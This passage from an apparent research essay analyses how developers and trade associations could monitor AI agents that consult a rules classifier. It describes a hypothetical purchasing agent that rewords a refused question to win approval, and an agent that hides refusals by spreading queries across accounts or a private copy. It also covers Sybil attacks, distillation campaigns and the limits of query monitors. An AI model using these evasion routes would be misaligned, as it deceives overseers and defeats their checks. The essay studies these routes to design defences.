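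A more experimental approach would reward informative questions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) based the reward on how much a model's reasoning revealed about its own output, with no monitor involved. This made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative. A developer could similarly reward consultations that make the agent's next act easy to predict. That might discourage vague descriptions, but it wouldn't help with the purchasing agent's 10:09 question, which made the act perfectly predictable but didn't mention the official.

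Whatever the developer changes, it should hold back some evidence from outside the log as a check on training, such as comparisons between approved descriptions and purchase records. A random fifth of the log would be a poor choice, because an agent that has learned to produce cleaner logs will do so in that fifth too. If suspicious questions become rarer while mismatches between descriptions and purchases stay as common, training has probably improved the log more than the agent's behavior.

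Ordinary traffic would rarely show a drop in evasion clearly. With the earlier figures, about 2,038 of 100,000 sessions contain a mismatch, and only 40 of those are evasive. Halving evasion would remove 20 mismatches, well within the normal random variation of about 45. Planted test cases are more sensitive. If evasion fell from 20 to 10 percent across 300 of them, the count would drop from 60 to 30, which is unlikely to be chance.

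The developer must also not use these tests to choose between versions of the agent. If it trains 20 versions and releases the one that scores best, it is selecting agents for passing the tests and will need new tests.

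## What if questions are spread over many identities or put to a private copy?

Methods for interpreting a query log depend on knowing which questions came from the same operator. Suppose the retailer has two accounts with the trade association's classifier, perhaps because it once bought a smaller chain. One account sends the 10:02 question and gets a refusal, and the other sends the 10:09 question and gets an approval. In the log, these look like two companies, one that accepted a refusal and one that asked an ordinary question about late deliveries, so a rule that looks for questions with the same operator, supplier and act finds no match.

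If the monitor compared all questions about the same supplier, regardless of operator, it would also group questions from honest retailers that share the supplier. Suppose 20 retailers, including the purchasing agent's, buy from the supplier, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of asking about dropping it in a given week. There is then a 32 percent chance that at least one other retailer asks in the same week as the agent. With 200 retailers, the chance is 98 percent. The questions would also come in bursts, because a problem such as a flooded warehouse delays the supplier's deliveries to all its customers.

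A log can also make several askers look like one. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a single agent identity can run as hundreds of instances at once, all with the same credential. If two instances of the purchasing agent were working that morning, the one that asked at 10:09 might never have seen the 10:02 refusal. A log should therefore record both the operator, so that a monitor can link related questions, and the instance, so that an investigator can tell whether the instance that asked again had seen the first answer.

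### Why one party can pose as many

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that no large open network can rule this out without a trusted authority. In its model, computers get information about each other only through messages. A computer without a trusted authority to ask can check whether two identities belong to different parties only by running its own test or relying on reports from other participants.

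A test of whether identities belong to different parties has to demand something one party couldn't do alone, such as solving a separate puzzle for each identity within a time limit. But the weakest honest participant must be able to pass, so a party with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. A chain with 1,000 times the computing power of the smallest retailer could pose as 1,000 retailers. If the tests aren't all simultaneous, one computer can take them in turn and pose as any number of participants.

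Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs *q* existing participants to vouch for it, *q* dishonest participants can admit any number of invented identities. Even one dishonest participant with minimal resources can obtain several identities if the honest ones run their tests at different times. With 40 honest participants and *q* = 4, it can obtain ten.

Douceur concludes that preventing Sybil attacks would require all participants in a network to have nearly equal resources and to be tested at the same time, which is unrealistic at a large scale. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that only trusted certification could eliminate these attacks completely, but that Douceur doesn't explain how to ensure that the certifying authority gives each party only one identity.

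A trade association is in a better position than the operator of a public classifier, because it already decides which companies may join. It can give each member one credential and require all of that member's agents to present it. A public classifier has no membership list. It could identify users by payment card or internet address, but then its log would depend on whoever issues those. Douceur warns that a seemingly unrelated change by such an issuer can undermine a system that relies on it.

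Counting agents instead of operators wouldn't help. Some systems try to limit each person to one account by checking biometric data or social connections. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that these checks don't work for AI agents, which have no body and cost almost nothing to copy, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct.

### 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) shows how many false accounts people will create when they have enough to gain. It reports that three AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each, and a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

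Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a later, larger campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. It involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July and more than 3,500 accounts at its peak.

The prompts in the February campaigns were unusually repetitive and narrow, but Anthropic identified the labs behind them mainly from IP addresses, other request data and technical infrastructure. Other companies had also seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail.

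Copying a model requires a huge number of answers, so a monitor has many queries to examine. An operator that wants to hide one refusal needs only one extra account and one extra question. The distillation campaigns show that using thousands of false identities is practical, but they provide little evidence of how easily a monitor could spot the retailer's two accounts.

### Finding linked accounts from their questions

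*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies what a company can learn from the questions alone when every other clue linking the accounts has failed. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Khilar treated each anonymized IP address as one account. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from 56 weeks, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in any design choice.

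Khilar added simulated copying campaigns to this real traffic. Each used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 questions a week, and no account was busier than a typical user. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It turns each account's questions into vectors and combines them into a profile of the account's topics.
2. It compares the profiles with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks.
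3. It looks for the group of accounts whose profiles differ from that traffic in the most similar way.
4. It raises an alarm if the group stands out more than nearly all the groups it found in past weeks.

The fourth step is necessary because ordinary users' queries can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users that week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

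Simple campaigns took their questions from a published set of math problems. Three versions of the monitor caught them in 86 to 100 percent of the 17 weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. On the earlier data, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of them. Examining accounts in groups therefore helps a great deal when a campaign is large and uniform.

But the monitor could not distinguish copying campaigns from honest users who were testing a model. Khilar simulated groups that ran a standard math test from ten accounts, as a customer comparing models might. The three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in 87, 100 and 97 percent of weeks for these groups, against 86, 100 and 97 percent for the copying campaigns. The monitor detects accounts that shift to a topic together, whatever their reason.

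Khilar also proves that if an ordinary group behaving exactly like a campaign appears in a share π of weeks, no test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch more than α/π of such campaigns. If α is 1 percent and such a group appears in one week in ten, the monitor can catch at most 10 percent of the campaigns.

Honest tests also make each alarm less informative. Suppose a campaign runs in 1 week in 100, and the monitor catches 90 percent of campaigns with a 2 percent false-alarm rate. About 31 percent of alarms would then come from campaigns. If honest tests also run in a tenth of the other weeks and trigger the alarm in 90 percent of those weeks, that share falls to about 8 percent. Labeling test traffic would help, as it did with near-variants.

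The campaigns also had to make up a large share of the accounts compared, which was 14 to 50 percent in the successful tests. At 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably with few false alarms. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05 percent, and the retailer's two accounts among 1,000 would be 0.2 percent.

WildChat records consumer chats, and several people can share an internet address, so the exact figures may not apply to a query log. Ordinary coordination could well be higher in a query log, since unrelated companies would send almost identically worded questions all day if many members bought their purchasing agent from the same vendor.

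Question patterns work better when added to identity checks. When Khilar gave the monitor 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, as if other evidence had already linked them, it found 96 to 100 percent of the total. Khilar also gave it the number of accounts to look for, which made the test easier. Still, an association that learned from payment records that two accounts belonged to one retailer could use their questions to look for more of that retailer's accounts.

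### A classifier that anyone can download

An operator that can download the classifier and run it on its own computers can avoid the log without using false accounts. There is no evidence yet on how operators would use a private copy.

A downloadable classifier has advantages. Outsiders could test it on thousands of cases and check whether it treats small and large members alike. A question about an unannounced merger would never leave the retailer's network, so the association could not leak it or hand it to a court. The retailer's lawyers would also have less reason to tell its agents not to ask.

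However, the association would have no record of these questions. The purchasing agent could try any number of descriptions in private and send only the last one to the official classifier. In the earlier example, 60 evasive sessions and 999 innocent ones contained near-variants. If 90 percent of the evasive sessions moved to private copies and the innocent ones stayed, only 6 of the evasive sessions would remain in the log, and the probability that a flagged session was evasive would fall from 5.7 to 0.6 percent. If innocent sessions moved at the same rate, the probability would stay at 5.7 percent, but the log would still contain only 6 of the 60 evasive sessions.

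Silence would also mean less. An agent that never consulted the official classifier might have asked a private copy and obeyed the answer.

Refusing to release the classifier would only partly prevent this. The distillation campaigns show that outsiders can copy much of a hosted model's behavior by collecting its answers, and a classifier that answers only "permitted" or "not permitted" is presumably easier to imitate. The association also has to publish its rules if it wants members to follow them, so any capable language model could use them to predict the classifier's answers. These predictions would be least reliable in borderline cases, where an evasive operator would most want to practice.

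For routine advisory questions, openness probably matters more than the log, because even a small chilling effect can cancel the log's benefit. A private copy removes most of that effect, and the association could still hold members responsible for false descriptions. Where one violation could do severe harm, the log matters more, so the association could keep the classifier on its own servers and let independent auditors test it there.

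Signed receipts would restore part of the record. A private copy can't produce the official signature, so if a trading partner insists on a receipt, the operator has to put at least one question to the official classifier, where it is logged. But the receipt can't show how many descriptions the operator tried in private, or any refusal sent to an account that nobody has linked to the operator.

A receipt also doesn't show that the description was true. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a related cryptographic proof that data came from a particular server unaltered. Such a proof could authenticate the classifier's answer, but the late deliveries would still be the agent's own claim. As *AI Identity* notes, an agent's credentials can also pass every check while the agent follows an attacker's instructions, so a valid receipt doesn't establish whose purpose the agent was serving.

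### Registering agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools that could identify the operator and the instance behind each log entry. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. An agent ID identifies one running instance. It could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so an investigator could see when one sub-agent got a refusal and another sent the reworded question.

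*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a legal requirement to register agents. Anyone harmed by an agent could look up whom to sue, as people already can with companies. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so revoking the registration would quickly cut the agent off from the market.

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met to discuss infrastructure of this kind. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe their design, in which each agent gets a pseudonym from a third-party registry that records who is responsible for the agent. A business dealing with the agent could ignore the pseudonym, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the agent is authorized to do. A neutral party could hold the sensitive data and release it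 only through legal process after an agent caused harm.

This design wouldn't automatically expose the retailer's two accounts, because the registry could link two pseudonyms to one company without sharing that link with the classifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests stricter controls, under which each person would have at most one root credential and others could see when several agents belong to the same person or company. Giving each operator a stable pseudonym, as described earlier, would provide an association with most of this benefit with less exposure. If the registry gave the operator different pseudonyms for other services, a website couldn't match its own records with the association's.

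*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that follows a similar principle. The paper was written before the system's launch, which its operators had planned for the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows the verified person, and the State Information Center knows which pseudonym an agent belongs to, so neither can identify the agent's owner alone. Some of the paper's authors work for agencies that run the system. The paper acknowledges that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, and that an operator can use a straw principal, a real person or company that registers an agent on someone else's behalf. A straw principal would also defeat the association's check.

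National systems may also not recognize each other's agent identities. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that in June China released seven guidance documents on connecting agents, and that there is no international consensus yet on managing agents' identities.

It isn't settled whether registration needs a law. The workshop's design could start with voluntary industry standards, but Hadfield argues that private systems can govern only their own members and that relations with outsiders require public registration. A private registry would therefore be enough for the association's classifier, but a classifier open to everyone would probably need a public registry.

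Registration does little about private copies of a classifier, because businesses would check an agent's registration when it deals with them, not when it queries a copy on its operator's own computer. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open-weights model it downloads for internal use. Chan and colleagues warn that certifying developers and cloud providers may not work if many users modify and run their own agents.

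Registration also reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. If activity records tied to agent IDs leaked, attackers could pick out valuable agents and learn which services they use. IDs can also be stolen. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu add that people might have to keep proving they aren't agents.

Small operators would find registration hardest to afford. *Binding Agent ID* relies on verification of a legal entity to make each identity costly, but a flat cost can deter honest users more than dishonest ones. If a new identity cost $500, the purchasing agent in the earlier calculation would still gain by buying one just to ask its misleading second question, which was worth $590 to it. A routine check of an act with a 1 percent chance of being forbidden was worth only about $20 after the cost of asking. A small retailer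 would need 25 such checks to recover the $500, while a large retailer might make that many in a morning.

The association could avoid charging small members by verifying each company once, when it joins, and paying for this from general dues. It could also let anyone ask routine questions anonymously and require identification only for serious acts, such as ending a supply contract. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu similarly recommend stricter ID requirements for more consequential actions. An evasive operator could practice with anonymous questions, as it could with a private copy, but it would still have to put its name to the description it finally relied on.
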